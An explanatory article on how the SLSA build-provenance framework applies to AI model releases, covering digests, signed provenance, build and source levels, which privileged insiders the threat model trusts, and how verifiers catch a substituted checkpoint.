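# What the SLSA build-provenance threat model assumes about privileged insiders

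## What SLSA certifies and how a model release resembles a software build

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an open specification for tracing a piece of software back to its source code. A company that follows it keeps signed records of how each program was built, so anyone who receives the program can check that it came from the expected code by the expected process. SLSA was written for software, but its rules apply to any artifact, meaning any fixed file or set of files, including an AI model.

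AI labs also have a reason to want these records. Before a release, a lab runs safety evaluations on a particular set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. If different weights are released, because somebody picked the wrong file or swapped it on purpose, the results don't apply to the released model. These results can lead a lab to cancel a release. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns from internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

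Labs save a model's weights many times during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. The reviewed checkpoint is the one the lab has evaluated and approved for release. The task is to prove that the released weights are the reviewed checkpoint, or at least were derived from it in a known way.

### Digests, signatures and provenance

The proof starts with a digest, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 reads the whole file and returns 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. A lab can therefore record the 64-character digest when an evaluation begins and later check hundreds of gigabytes of weights against it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta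 and colleagues, 2024), lists a SHA-256 hash among the details that Google records for its models.

Anyone can compute a digest, so a digital signature is needed to show who vouches for it. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The signature doesn't prove that the message is true. Anyone who obtains the private key can sign a false message, and the signature will still be valid. Much of SLSA therefore concerns who can access the key.

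An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. Provenance is the attestation at the centre of SLSA: it names the platform that made the artifact, the process and the inputs. Smith (2025), in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, compares it to a receipt. In the format that SLSA recommends, the main fields are

- the subject, which is the name and digest of the output;
- the identity of the builder;
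- the build type, which fixes how to read the other fields;
- the external parameters, which are the inputs that the person requesting the build chose;
- the resolved dependencies, which are the other artifacts that the build fetched.

For a fine-tuned model, these could be the digest of the new weights, the lab's training platform, a label for fine-tuning jobs, one revision of a configuration repository, and the digests of the starting checkpoint and the dataset.

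Software reaches its users in four stages. Developers write and review source code, a build turns the code and its dependencies into a package, the producer (the organisation that owns the software) publishes the package, and a consumer downloads and runs it. SLSA lists attacks that have occurred at every stage. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected money to themselves. The SolarWinds attackers got into the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. The Codecov attackers bypassed the build and used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket that users downloaded from.

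### The levels

Version 1.2 of SLSA sorts its requirements into a Build track and a Source track. A producer can climb one without climbing the other.

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes in the release process |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
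| Build 3 | The platform keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | The code lives in a version control system | Confusion over which revision is which |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the full history and issues provenance for each revision | Unrecorded or rewritten changes |
| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own technical controls | Lapses in those controls |
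| Source 4 | Two trusted people review every change to a protected branch | A change by one person acting alone |

A protected branch is a line of development that people can change only through the prescribed process. In SLSA, the build platform covers everything that one must trust for a build to run faithfully, including hardware, people and organisations. Within the platform, the control plane starts the builds and signs the provenance. The users who run builds, whom SLSA calls tenants, are untrusted and have no access to the control plane.

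SLSA's Build levels differ in how hard it is to forge a provenance record. At level 1, forgery is trivial. At level 2, it takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. According to SLSA, this should mainly deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At level 3, it requires exploiting a vulnerability, which SLSA describes as beyond the capabilities of most adversaries. That estimate assumes that the build platform and its administrators are trustworthy.

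Version 1.2 was still current in December 2026, and SLSA's *Tracks*, a working draft for the next version, lists it as such. The draft adds two tracks. A Build Environment track would help detect tampering with the machines that run builds, and a Dependency track would grade how an organisation takes in third-party components. The Build Environment requirements may still change significantly, according to SLSA's *Current activities*. The draft's Build track still stops at level 3.

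A SLSA level describes only how an artifact was produced, so a model that helps people build weapons can have flawless Build level 3 provenance. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and offers no solution when the producer of closed-source software is malicious. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a paper on AI agents, accepts a signed SLSA record as evidence of build provenance but warns against treating it as proof that a system is safe.

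### Verification in three steps

Provenance has no effect until somebody checks it, and SLSA calls whoever does this the verifier. The verifier may be a package registry that checks uploads, a consumer's own software that checks at download, or a separate monitoring service.

The verifier first checks the key. Someone has configured the verifier in advance with a list of recognised builders, their public keys and the highest Build level to accept from each. A builder that claims level 3 may therefore get credit only for level 2. A builder not on the list gets level 1 at most.

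Then the verifier computes the artifact's digest and compares it with the digest in the provenance's subject field. Without this check, an attacker could pair a harmful file with genuine provenance for a harmless one.

Finally, the verifier compares the provenance with expectations, the values it has to show for this particular package. SLSA recommends checking at least the builder, the official source repository, the build type and the external parameters, and rejecting any parameter that the verifier does not recognise. The producer can state the expectations, the source repository can define them, or the verifier can accept the first version it sees and flag later changes. Anyone who can change the expectations without a second person's approval can make almost anything pass, so SLSA suggests two-party control over changes to them. Checking the dependencies in the same way is optional.

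SLSA's guide to assessing build platforms defines the attacker's aim formally, which shows why the three checks belong together. Suppose a build with external parameters P produces an artifact with digest X, and a build with parameters P′ produces one with digest Y. The attacker wants provenance indicating that P produced Y. In a lab, P might be the approved fine-tuning configuration and P′ the same configuration with one more dataset. Accurate provenance for Y lists P′ and fails the comparison with expectations. Accurate provenance for X fails the digest match, because the file's digest is Y. The attacker therefore needs a false record that pairs P with Y, signed with a trusted key. To get that signature, the attacker must steal the key or trick the platform that holds it into signing.

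### From one ladder to two tracks

There is a gap in this argument, and it comes from a requirement that SLSA once had and dropped.

SLSA grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg, Google's internal system for keeping unauthorised programs off its servers. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google released SLSA publicly in 2021 and soon donated it to the Open Source Security Foundation, a cross-industry body. Version 0.1 had a single set of four levels that combined source and build requirements. Level 4, the "ideal end state", required two-person review of all changes and a hermetic build. In a hermetic build, the build script declares every input in advance by a reference that cannot change, the control plane fetches and checks the inputs, and the build steps run without network access. Level 4 also required builds to be reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give bit-for-bit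 identical output, but it allowed exceptions if producers could justify them.

SLSA's early requirements were demanding. Version 1.0, published on 19 April 2023, limited the scope to builds and reduced the number of levels to three. Version 1.1, announced in April 2025 (SLSA, 2025), clarified the threat model and the verification procedure. Version 1.2, released on 24 November 2025, restored the source requirements in fuller form on a separate track. No current level requires hermetic builds, but version 1.2 mentions them among ideas for a possible Build level 4.

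Level 3 requires an isolated build, which no other build or person can influence except through recorded parameters. An isolated build may still download whatever it requests, and at all three levels the provenance lists dependencies on a "best effort" basis. Suppose the approved training script downloads a dataset by name while it runs, and someone has altered the data stored under that name. The external parameters are still P, the platform signs an accurate record, and both the digest and the expectations match, but the model has been trained on data that nobody approved. This is plausible, since Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that datasets often change through cleaning, copying and extension without getting a new version number.

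### Training as a build

Chaudhuri and colleagues define a build as any process that turns input artifacts and parameters into output artifacts. Training fits that definition, and so does everything a lab later does to the weights. In the mapping below, the source, dependencies, build and package rows come from Chaudhuri and colleagues, and the remaining rows follow from SLSA's definitions.

| SLSA term | Ordinary software | Model release |
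|---|---|---|
| Source | Code that people wrote or reviewed | Training code, model architecture, configuration |
| Dependencies | Libraries and build tools | Training framework, datasets, earlier checkpoints |
| Build | Compiling and packaging | Training, fine-tuning, quantization |
| External parameters | Which repository and build script to use | Which code revision, settings and starting checkpoint to use |
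| Build platform | Hosted build service | Training cluster, its scheduler and the people who run them |
| Tenant | Developer who starts a build | Researcher who starts a training run |
| Package | Program that users install | Released weights |
| Distribution | Package registry | Model hub or the lab's own servers |

Quantization converts the weights into numbers of lower precision, so that the model runs faster and on smaller machines. A record of any of these steps can be detailed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about the datasets and how the run sampled them, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the accelerator chips and their drivers, and the run's logs. The digest of the resulting weights would tie these claims to one artifact.

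In this table's terms, a chat model would go through three builds. Pretraining produces a base checkpoint. Fine-tuning starts from it and produces a second checkpoint, which the lab evaluates and approves. Engineers then quantize the approved checkpoint and release the result. Each build should have its own provenance, and the second and third should list the previous checkpoint's digest among their dependencies. The evaluators never saw the released file's digest, and only the provenance from the quantization build connects that file to the weights they tested.

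A SLSA level applies to one build in such a chain and does not carry over to the next. The quantized file can be at Build level 3 while the base checkpoint has no provenance. SLSA's designers chose this because otherwise every producer would have to wait for all of its suppliers. A lab that advertises a level 3 release may thus be vouching only for a short conversion step after months of training.

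Reviewers also examine models at a different stage from ordinary software. With ordinary software, they read the source, and provenance lets them assume that their review still applies to the finished program. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that no human can analyse a model's weights to predict what it will do, so evaluators test the finished model instead. If the lab releases the reviewed checkpoint untouched, matching two digests is enough to show that it is the one the evaluators tested, provided that the lab honestly recorded which digest they tested. Provenance becomes necessary when the file changes after the evaluation. It is also useful for checking how the evaluated model was produced, since tests cover a small fraction of possible inputs and can easily miss a backdoor that somebody trained into the model.

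Even a perfect record of quantization doesn't show whether the verdict on the original weights still applies to the converted ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider the loss of precision too small to cause wrong predictions, but this concerns accuracy in general, and a lab would need to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) warns more generally that if a pipeline misses a dependency, a governance decision can rest on a result for a different computation. A cautious lab would evaluate the quantized file as well.

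The table has no row for evaluation, because evaluation doesn't change the weights and so is not a build. Its result can still become an attestation. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest running evaluations in a protected environment and signing the scores. The lab's release system could then require both a signed evaluation and valid provenance for the same digest.

Some training fits SLSA's build model less well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a checkpoint's answers during training, and the ratings shape the next set of weights. Part of the input therefore does not exist when the build starts, so no one can declare or review it beforehand.

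Google was already adopting SLSA for its own models in April 2024, but found the higher Build levels particularly hard to reach because training runs are long, costly and difficult to isolate. *Sentry* (2025) describes a Google initiative to bring SLSA and Sigstore, a free signing service, to the whole machine-learning life cycle. *Atlas* (2025) combines provenance tracking with hardware security features.

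## Which insiders the threat model covers and which it trusts

Whether provenance can protect a model release from the lab's own staff depends on which staff SLSA treats as possible attackers. SLSA sorts people by their access and, based on its design principles, distrusts some completely and relies on others.

### Two principles and what they imply about people

One rule in SLSA's *Guiding principles* is "trust platforms, verify artifacts". An organisation examines a small number of platforms closely and by hand, then uses software to check the many artifacts they produce. In SLSA's example, a security engineer analyses the architecture and implementation of a build platform. If the platform meets the requirements, verifiers add its public keys to their lists of recognised builders.

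SLSA counts the people who run a platform as part of it, so a verifier who accepts the platform's key also trusts everyone who can access the key, or the machines that use it, not to abuse that access. Provenance for an individual artifact doesn't name these people, and routine checks don't reassess them.

Another rule, "trust code, not individuals", concerns the people who write and publish software. SLSA's reason for it is that code is static and can be analyzed, whereas people make mistakes, lose control of their credentials and sometimes act maliciously. Somebody with write access to a package registry could replace a release, so SLSA calls for a secure trail from each release back to its source code. The trail prevents a trusted developer from tampering with code after committing it. A lab can apply this rule to its training code and configuration, which people can read. Nobody can read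 model weights in the same way, so the trail from the weights has to lead back to inputs that reviewers can understand.

The two rules conflict at the build platform, because individuals administer it. There SLSA follows the rule about platforms and trusts the administrators.

### What each insider can do

SLSA's *Verifying build platforms* describes three kinds of attacker, each with all the powers of the one before. All three aim to subvert a particular build, such as the one that produces a lab's release model.

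A contributor can start builds, choose their external parameters and run any code inside them. Contributors can also read the target's source code and build from a modified copy. In a lab, a contributor could be any researcher with an account on the training cluster. They could copy the release configuration, add a dataset and train a model that outwardly resembles the approved one.

A project maintainer can also start builds under the target's own name, modify its source repository and change its configuration. The lead of the team that fine-tunes the release model might have these powers. In the notation used earlier, a contributor can obtain the unwanted model Y only with parameters P′, which the verifier rejects, but a maintainer can change the files P refers to so that the official build produces Y. Provenance for that build is accurate and matches expectations, so the lab has to catch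 the change in source review.

A build-platform administrator can run arbitrary code on the platform, read and modify network traffic, use the control plane's cryptographic secrets and log in to build environments remotely. The administrator can use the signing key to sign a record that pairs P with Y without running a build. They can also log in during the official build and alter the weights as it produces them, without touching the record.

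A similar set of profiles appears in SLSA's *Source*, a guide to assessing source control systems, the platforms that host repositories and enforce their rules. Contributors can upload content and propose changes to protected branches. Maintainers decide what the repository is for, who may contribute and which security controls apply, including those that enforce review. Source-system administrators can bypass the maintainers' controls, change how the system behaves and use its signing keys.

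SLSA's example of this last kind of power is an employee of a hosting service who installs a modified server that sends malicious source code to one build client and the normal code to everyone else. In a lab, the training cluster could receive an altered configuration while every reviewer still saw the approved one. The cluster would reject the altered copy if it requested the files by digest, but could accept it if it requested the latest version of a branch.

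The profiles in version 1.2 don't separate powers that a person can use alone from powers that need somebody else's agreement, though a note in an early draft, SLSA's *Verifying Build Systems*, suggested doing so. The same profile fits an administrator who can use the signing key at any time and one who needs a colleague's approval for each use, although they pose very different risks.

The routine checks assume a much weaker attacker. SLSA's advice on comparing provenance with expectations assumes an attacker who can start a build and publish to the registry, but who can't write to the source repository and has no insider access to trusted systems. Its corresponding advice for source code assumes that the attacker can't subvert the controls that the source control system enforces. A lab that runs only these checks is protected against a contributor, but a maintainer already has more access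 than the attacker the build-side check is meant to stop.

### The insiders side by side

SLSA's threat catalogue adds several people to these profiles, including colluding reviewers and administrators of the registry that stores finished files. The table shows how version 1.2 treats each of them.

| Insider | What the person can do | What SLSA offers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Run builds with their own code and parameters; propose source changes | Isolated builds, provenance that tenants cannot forge, review of changes | Build 3 and Source 4 cover it |
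| Project maintainer | Change the official source and build configuration | Two-party review; a complete record of external parameters | Source 4 and Build 3 cover it |
| Maintainer with control over repository rules | Switch off review, push a change, switch review back on | Advice that the source control system must prevent and detect such abuse | The verifier must judge |
| Holder of upload credentials | Replace a finished file or edit its provenance | Digest and signature checks | Build 2 covers it |
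| Registry administrator | Replace a file after publication | The same checks, run outside the registry | Build 2 covers it |
| Two colluding reviewers | Write and approve a harmful change | A suggestion to require more reviewers, or more senior ones | SLSA disclaims it |
| Careless or deceived reviewer | Approve a harmful change unknowingly | A clear display of the change, but no test of whether anyone understood it | SLSA disclaims it |
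| Source-system administrator | Bypass repository controls, alter the system, use its keys | Questions for assessing the platform | The verifier must judge |
| Build-platform administrator | Alter builds, forge provenance, use the signing key | Questions for assessing the platform | The verifier must judge |
| Producer | Release a harmful artifact through the official process | No direct protection | SLSA disclaims it |

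The registry administrator is an exception among the administrators because a Build level constrains this role. The build platform signs the provenance before the file reaches the registry, so a file substituted later fails the digest check. A lab therefore does not need to trust the engineers who run its storage for finished weights, if the check runs on machines those engineers do not control. SLSA recommends end-to-end signing because it removes the need to trust the distribution platform.

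Switching a repository's controls off and on again is a borderline case. SLSA's Source track requires the source control system to track each control's continuity, which must restart from a later revision if somebody adds a change while the control is off. A system that records this accurately would expose the trick. The catalogue still leaves this threat to the verifier, presumably because the evidence is only as reliable as the system that records it.

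### What the label "verification" means

SLSA's catalogue labels most threats with what addresses them. The theft of signing keys is labelled "Build L3" because a platform must keep its keys away from tenants to reach that level. A build from an unofficial copy of the code is labelled "Expectations" because the verifier will find the wrong repository in the provenance.

Three threats are labeled "verification" instead: a highly privileged repository user who disables its controls, a source-platform administrator who abuses privileges, and an attacker who gains administrator permissions on the build platform. SLSA doesn't define the label, but it gives essentially the same solution for all three: consumers should reject the platform's claims unless they trust that it has sufficient controls against such abuse. Checking a signature or digest won't help, because an administrator who controls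 the signing key can make both checks pass. The label means that no level tests the control, and the consumer has to decide whether to trust the platform.

The catalogue states that platforms must have controls to prevent and detect abuse by administrators, such as two-person approval and audit logs. However, the requirements for the Build levels do not list these controls. They include a general duty to follow good security practice, and SLSA leaves the details of that duty to other standards. A platform could therefore meet the specific requirements for Build level 3 even if one administrator could forge its provenance alone.

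Two nearly identical examples in SLSA could produce the same weights, but SLSA's levels address only one of them. In that example, a project's owner logs in to a build environment and alters a build in progress. According to SLSA, level 3 requires complete external parameters, so the provenance would list the owner's access or actions and fail the comparison with expectations. In the other example, an attacker alters a running build through the remote access that the platform gives its on-call engineers for debugging. No SLSA level addresses this threat, and SLSA only advises considering whether the platform's controls are good enough.

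To make that decision, a consumer needs to know roughly how many employees have privileged access, what they could do with it and what would stop them. Provenance doesn't contain this information, as SLSA acknowledged in its early draft. Operators may publish their own answers or seek certification from an outside auditor. Certification doesn't require them to publish the evidence.

The draft also proposed attaching this judgement to each artifact. Provenance from a level 3 platform would have had to include a separate, time-limited attestation of the platform's capabilities, secured with keys belonging to whoever vouched for the platform. The version 1.2 guidance does not require this. Verifiers now record their judgement of a platform's administrators only in their own settings, as the highest level they will accept from that platform.

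A lab that runs its own cluster and release checks employs the administrators it is judging. SLSA considers use within one organisation the easiest case because trust doesn't have to cross an organisational boundary. This is reasonable when management wants protection from individual staff, but a customer or regulator must either take the lab's word or rely on an outside assessment. SLSA suggests that customers of software vendors can demand certification by a third-party auditor, and the same demand would make sense for model weights.

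### Two meanings of "insider"

SLSA's descriptions of Build level 3 seem to contradict each other. The listed benefits include preventing tampering during the build by "insider threats, compromised credentials, or other tenants", but according to SLSA's verification guidance, level 3 does not cover a compromise of the platform itself, for example "by a malicious insider".

The insiders in the list of benefits are tenants, who work for the producer and use the platform to run builds, while the malicious insider in the warning is an administrator of the platform. The technical requirements support this reading, since level 3's rules on isolation and signing keys constrain tenants and their builds but not someone who controls the platform from outside the build.

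On a public build service, tenants and administrators usually work for different companies. In an example from SLSA version 0.1, the administrators of GitHub Actions, a hosted build service, are GitHub personnel. A developer whose company builds on GitHub Actions is an insider at that company but an ordinary tenant at GitHub. To forge provenance, the developer would have to defeat GitHub's isolation or find an accomplice on its staff.

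A lab that trains on its own cluster lacks that separation because its researchers and administrators have the same employer. SLSA's definitions also allow one person to hold several roles. Version 0.1 includes the extreme case of a developer who builds software on a personal workstation and so also administers the build machine, though such a build could not reach level 2.

Even on a well-run cluster, a lab might temporarily give a researcher administrator rights to repair a stalled training run. During that time, level 3's protections against tenants no longer constrain the researcher, yet the platform's provenance looks the same as before. Renting machines from a cloud provider restores the separation between tenants and administrators only for the layers the provider operates. If the lab's own engineers still run the job scheduler and the signing service, they remain administrators in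 SLSA's sense. Anyone assessing a lab's level 3 claim would therefore want to know whether the people with administrator rights also start training runs.

### From "ruled out" to "reduced"

SLSA version 0.1 made a much stronger claim, describing level 4 as the level at which "insider threats are ruled out". That level required two-person review and hermetic builds, and a second administrator had to approve any override of the platform's guarantees.

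SLSA's *Threats and mitigations*, a catalogue of threats from the same period, doesn't support so broad a claim. The specification was still in alpha, and "ruled out" was at best a goal. The catalogue assigned abuse by source-platform administrators to level 4 but listed the mitigation as "TBD". For build-platform administrators, it had only a reminder to write an entry similar to the one for source. It also acknowledged that GitHub offered no solution for a project owner who disabled a protection, pushed a change and restored the protection. Collusion, careless review and malicious producers were outside its scope.

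Version 1.0 narrowed SLSA's guarantees. It dropped the requirement for a second administrator's approval from the levels, and its catalogue, *Threats & mitigations*, left source threats to a future version. The catalogue filled its gap on build-platform administrators with the example of the on-call engineers and labelled the threat "verification", which leaves the decision about trusting these administrators to the consumer. Version 1.2 brought source threats back but gave abuse by source-platform administrators the same label, so consumers must decide about them too.

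The current wording is more careful, claiming that SLSA can "reduce insider risks within an organization you trust". SLSA does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. The claim for Source level 4 is only that it makes malicious changes harder to introduce. Even this protection assumes an honest organisation, so it is little help if the person directing the lab is the adversary.

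SLSA's newer text removed a safeguard against administrators but none against malicious producers, who were out of scope from the beginning. The old level 4 required a platform to prevent any administrator from overriding its guarantees alone. A release can now reach Build level 3 and Source level 4 without that safeguard. SLSA mentions a possible Platform Operations track that could reintroduce controls on privileged access, but the work it currently lists on new tracks concerns build environments and dependencies.

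### Is the line in the right place?

The best argument for trusting administrators is that some trust is unavoidable. Every check runs on a machine that somebody administers. A lab could install a second system to watch the first one's administrators, but the second system would need administrators too. There will therefore always be a trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for all the other protections to work, and SLSA is designed to keep it small.

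The effort of auditing is another reason to trust a few build platforms. An older version of SLSA's *Guiding principles* observes that nobody can harden and audit thousands of bespoke build systems, but that doing so for a few general-purpose ones is feasible. Users of open-source software benefit especially, since they can rely on a handful of platforms instead of thousands of developers with permission to upload packages. If properly examining a platform takes 100 working days and 10,000 packages are built on it, the work comes to about five minutes per package.

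A lab's training cluster may be the sort of bespoke system that takes a lot of work to audit, and the lab might release only ten models in the time that a public service builds thousands of packages. The same examination would then come to ten working days per release. That is little compared with months of training, so a lab can examine its administrators far more thoroughly than SLSA could reasonably ask of every software project.

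Concentrating trust also lets each administrator do more damage. If all of a lab's teams use one platform, as SLSA recommends, the lab has fewer systems to defend, but whoever controls that platform's signing key can forge provenance for every model the lab produces. The advice is still sound, but only if the lab puts the effort it saves into stronger controls over the key.

SLSA's treatment of administrators is also hard to reconcile with another of its principles, "prefer attestations over inferences". SLSA warns against inferring that an artifact is safe from a platform's permission settings, because configurations drift and "humans almost always end up getting in the access control lists". Yet a verifier who accepts a platform after an audit makes the same kind of inference about its administrators. SLSA recommends repeating the certification regularly, which limits how long an unnoticed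 change can do harm. The draft Build Environment track would go further for some components by having hardware measure the state of the machines that run builds.

A lab that needs a trusted base can still limit the power of each person inside it. If it requires two administrators to act together, it has to trust that no two of them will conspire, rather than trust each one separately. It can also reduce its reliance on any one platform. SLSA describes having independent build platforms repeat a build and compare the results, which can be more trustworthy than relying on a single platform. It does not require this, partly because owners of closed-source code would have to share it with outsiders or pay for several platforms of their own, probably at prohibitive cost. Repeating a large training run would cost far more, but quantizing the approved checkpoint a second time, on a platform with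 different administrators, would be cheap by comparison. If quantization gives identical output each time, a single administrator could then no longer swap the released file during that step without causing a mismatch.

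## Signed provenance for model checkpoints

SLSA leaves the verifier to decide whether to trust a platform's administrators. The provenance record is the main defence against the platform's tenants, and how much protection it provides depends on who fills in each field.

### How the control plane writes a record

A build starts when a tenant sends external parameters to the platform. The control plane interprets them, fetches the first dependencies, sets up a build environment and launches the job there. The tenant's code then controls that environment and may fetch more files. When the job ends, the control plane writes the provenance and signs it.

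The finished attestation has three layers. The innermost holds the details of the build, a statement around it attaches those details to the digests of particular files, and an envelope adds the signature. Suppose a lab fine-tunes a base checkpoint B and gets checkpoint C, which it evaluates and approves for release. A shortened record for C, with invented values, could look like this:

| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
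|---|---|---|
| Subject | Checkpoint C, digest 7c1e… | The tenant's job or the control plane |
| Builder | Lab training platform, release mode | The control plane |
| Build type | Fine-tuning job, version 2 | The control plane |
| External parameters | Repository `release-training`, branch `main`, file `finetune.yaml` | The tenant chooses them and the control plane records them |
| Resolved dependencies | Repository revision 41d0…; checkpoint B, 9ab2…; dataset, e603… | The control plane, or at level 2 possibly the tenant |
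| Internal parameters | Machine type, scheduler settings | The control plane |
| Run details | Run 8812, start and finish times | The control plane |

The verifier must check the external parameters because a tenant chose them. The internal parameters come from the platform, which the verifier already trusts, so they are optional in SLSA and mainly for debugging and investigating incidents.

SLSA also advises platforms to keep external parameters few and simple. If researchers could set the learning rate and dataset mix when they launch a job, the verifier would need expected values for both, and these might change with every run. In the example, those settings are in `finetune.yaml`, so the verifier only has to check that the platform read this file from the official repository and branch. Reviewers can examine the settings before the run starts.

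The builder field specifies "release mode" because a platform must use separate builder identities for modes whose security properties differ. A lab's cluster might have a debugging mode in which researchers can log in to running jobs. Records from that mode need their own builder identity, and preferably their own signing identity, so that the release check can reject them.

### What "unforgeable" means

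Build level 3 requires provenance to be unforgeable, which SLSA defines as "strongly resistant to forgery by tenants". Under this definition, some chance of forgery may remain, and an administrator who signs a false record with the platform's key doesn't breach the requirement.

At level 3, the platform must keep the signing key in a secure system that only the build service's own account can use, out of reach of the environment that runs the tenant's code. The control plane must also generate or verify every field in the provenance, with some exceptions. At level 2, the control plane already writes the provenance, and the platform needs some safeguard to stop tenants from tampering with it, but SLSA doesn't specify how strong that safeguard must be.

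The main exception is the subject, the digest of the output, which the tenant's job may report without confirmation from the control plane. SLSA treats this as harmless because a build could produce any file it claims by copying it from input to output. Suppose a researcher runs a job from a private copy of the repository and makes it report the digest of C. The record wrongly attributes C to the private copy, but a verifier that requires the official repository rejects the record. An attacker needs a record that attributes a different checkpoint to the official configuration. To get one, the attacker must make the official job report the wrong digest by changing its code or inputs, or by interfering while it runs.

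The list of dependencies, which level 2 allows the tenant to write, is a more worrying exception. Level 3 refers to level 2's exceptions but doesn't make clear whether this one still applies. Under SLSA, platforms should document any fields that tenants write, and a lab should at least require the control plane itself to record the digest of the starting checkpoint.

### Trying to release a substitute

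In the earlier notation, P is now the official repository, branch and configuration file, and X is C's digest, 7c1e…. An insider has made a private copy of the repository, added a dataset to the configuration, and trained a substitute, C′. The parameters of that job are P′, and the digest of C′ is Y (d48b…). The insider wants a signed record that P produced Y.

SLSA describes two ways an insider can get a false provenance record. The insider can tamper with the official build so that it outputs C′ while its record still shows P, or run the unofficial build and change its record from P′ to P. Level 3 addresses the first with its isolation rules and the second with its rules on unforgeable provenance.

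An insider who can do neither, but can upload files to the release storage, might still submit C′ and hope that it passes. A verifier that applies all the checks would reject each of these attempts:

| Submission | What passes | Why the verifier rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| C′ without a record | Nothing | The verifier requires a record |
| C′ with C's record | Signature and expectations | The record shows 7c1e…, but the file's digest is d48b… |
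| C′ with C's record, edited to show d48b… | Digest and expectations | The signature doesn't match the edited record |
| C′ with its own record | Signature and digest | The record shows the private copy of the repository |

The first rejection depends on how the lab configures the verifier, since a tool that only warns about missing provenance would let C′ through. The last rejection would also occur if the insider had trained C′ from the official repository but on another cluster, because the builder field would be wrong.

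A checkpoint from the official pipeline can still pass these checks even if nobody approved it. A fine-tuning run may save several checkpoints, and one from halfway through might not yet refuse dangerous requests reliably. If the platform issues provenance for it, the record shows the right builder, repository and parameters. The same is true of a model that the lab trained officially, evaluated and rejected. An insider could release either one with its own accurate record.

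To stop both, the release check needs valid provenance and the signed evaluation result described earlier, which must show that these exact weights passed.

SLSA's notation fits training imperfectly, because it treats P as leading to one digest, X. Training the same model twice often gives slightly different weights, and therefore two unrelated digests. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that deterministic builds are much harder to achieve in machine learning. If the lab reruns the official configuration and gets a digest other than X, it can't conclude that somebody tampered with the first run. For most training runs, the lab has to rely on the record the platform made at the time.

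### Accurate records that reveal little

The record for C is informative because it describes the job that created C's weights. A record of a later step can be just as accurate but contain no information about training.

Suppose the lab's last build is a packaging job that copies a checkpoint into the release directory. The insider gives it checkpoint C′ as input. The platform accurately records that the official packaging job ran and produced C′. SLSA counts this as a build because its definition includes processes that leave their input unchanged. If the input file's path is an external parameter and the verifier accepts any path, C′ passes every check with level 3 provenance.

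SLSA allows a verifier to accept a range of values only when every value in the range is safe, and some values here are not. The verifier should look up the digest of the packaging job's input and demand a record for that file too. No SLSA level requires this extra step. Each level covers a single build, and the platform lists the dependencies only on a best-effort basis.

Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss two ways to make the list more complete without changing how training jobs run. A lab can add logging to the software libraries that load datasets and save checkpoints, but it must then cover every way a job might read or write them. It can also mine the storage system's logs, which record all file accesses, although it is often hard to tell which model or dataset a low-level entry refers to. In 2024 Google was exploring the second method.

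The lab also has to decide how much detail to record about its data. A record might give only a dataset's name, or add a digest of the whole dataset, which would reveal any change. Chaudhuri and colleagues also consider committing to each training example separately, so that someone could later test whether a particular example was in the training data. Such a record would be larger and take more work to produce.

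### From the release back to pretraining

If the lab quantizes and packages C after the evaluation, the full chain of records for the release would be:

| Build | Output | Checkpoint it starts from | Other inputs to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | B, 9ab2… | None | Training code, text corpus |
| Fine-tuning | C, 7c1e… | B, 9ab2… | Configuration, fine-tuning dataset |
| Quantization | Q, 25f7… | C, 7c1e… | Conversion code |
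| Packaging | R, b036… | Q, 25f7… | Packaging script |

The verifier starts by computing the digest of the released file, R. It then finds the record with that digest, b036…, as its subject and checks the signature and expectations. The record lists Q's digest as an input, so the verifier finds Q's record and repeats the process until it reaches pretraining. It can go further back if the datasets have their own records. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating each cleaned or transformed dataset as a new one, with provenance that links to the original.

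Matching the digests from one record to the next would not catch every substitution. An insider could write a "quantization" script that reads C, discards it and outputs a converted version of C′. The record would correctly list C as an input. Only checking the record against the expectations for that build, which specify the official conversion code, would expose the substitution.

To show that R comes from the evaluated weights, a lab needs only the packaging and quantization records and a signed evaluation result for 7c1e…. The fine-tuning and pretraining records show whether those weights came from approved code and data. A lab that pretrained B before it kept provenance can therefore still prove that it released what it tested. It makes sense to start recording provenance with the release steps, where the builds are short and a swap would invalidate the evaluation.

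Real chains can be longer, because large training runs stop and restart. Each restart loads a saved checkpoint, which an insider may have replaced beforehand. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview with Mihai Maruseac, the leader of its AI working group, mentions cases in which interns sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint. The job restarted from it, and the resulting model performed badly. If the job had signed each checkpoint and checked the signature before loading it, an intern without access to the job's signing identity could not have made the change unnoticed.

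Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint of long jobs on shared machines. Their signing library left this off by default because signing large checkpoints can cause delays. Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023) reports that signing a 14-gigabyte model took 2.1 seconds in tests. At that rate, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about two and a half minutes, which may be tolerable if the run saves one every few hours.

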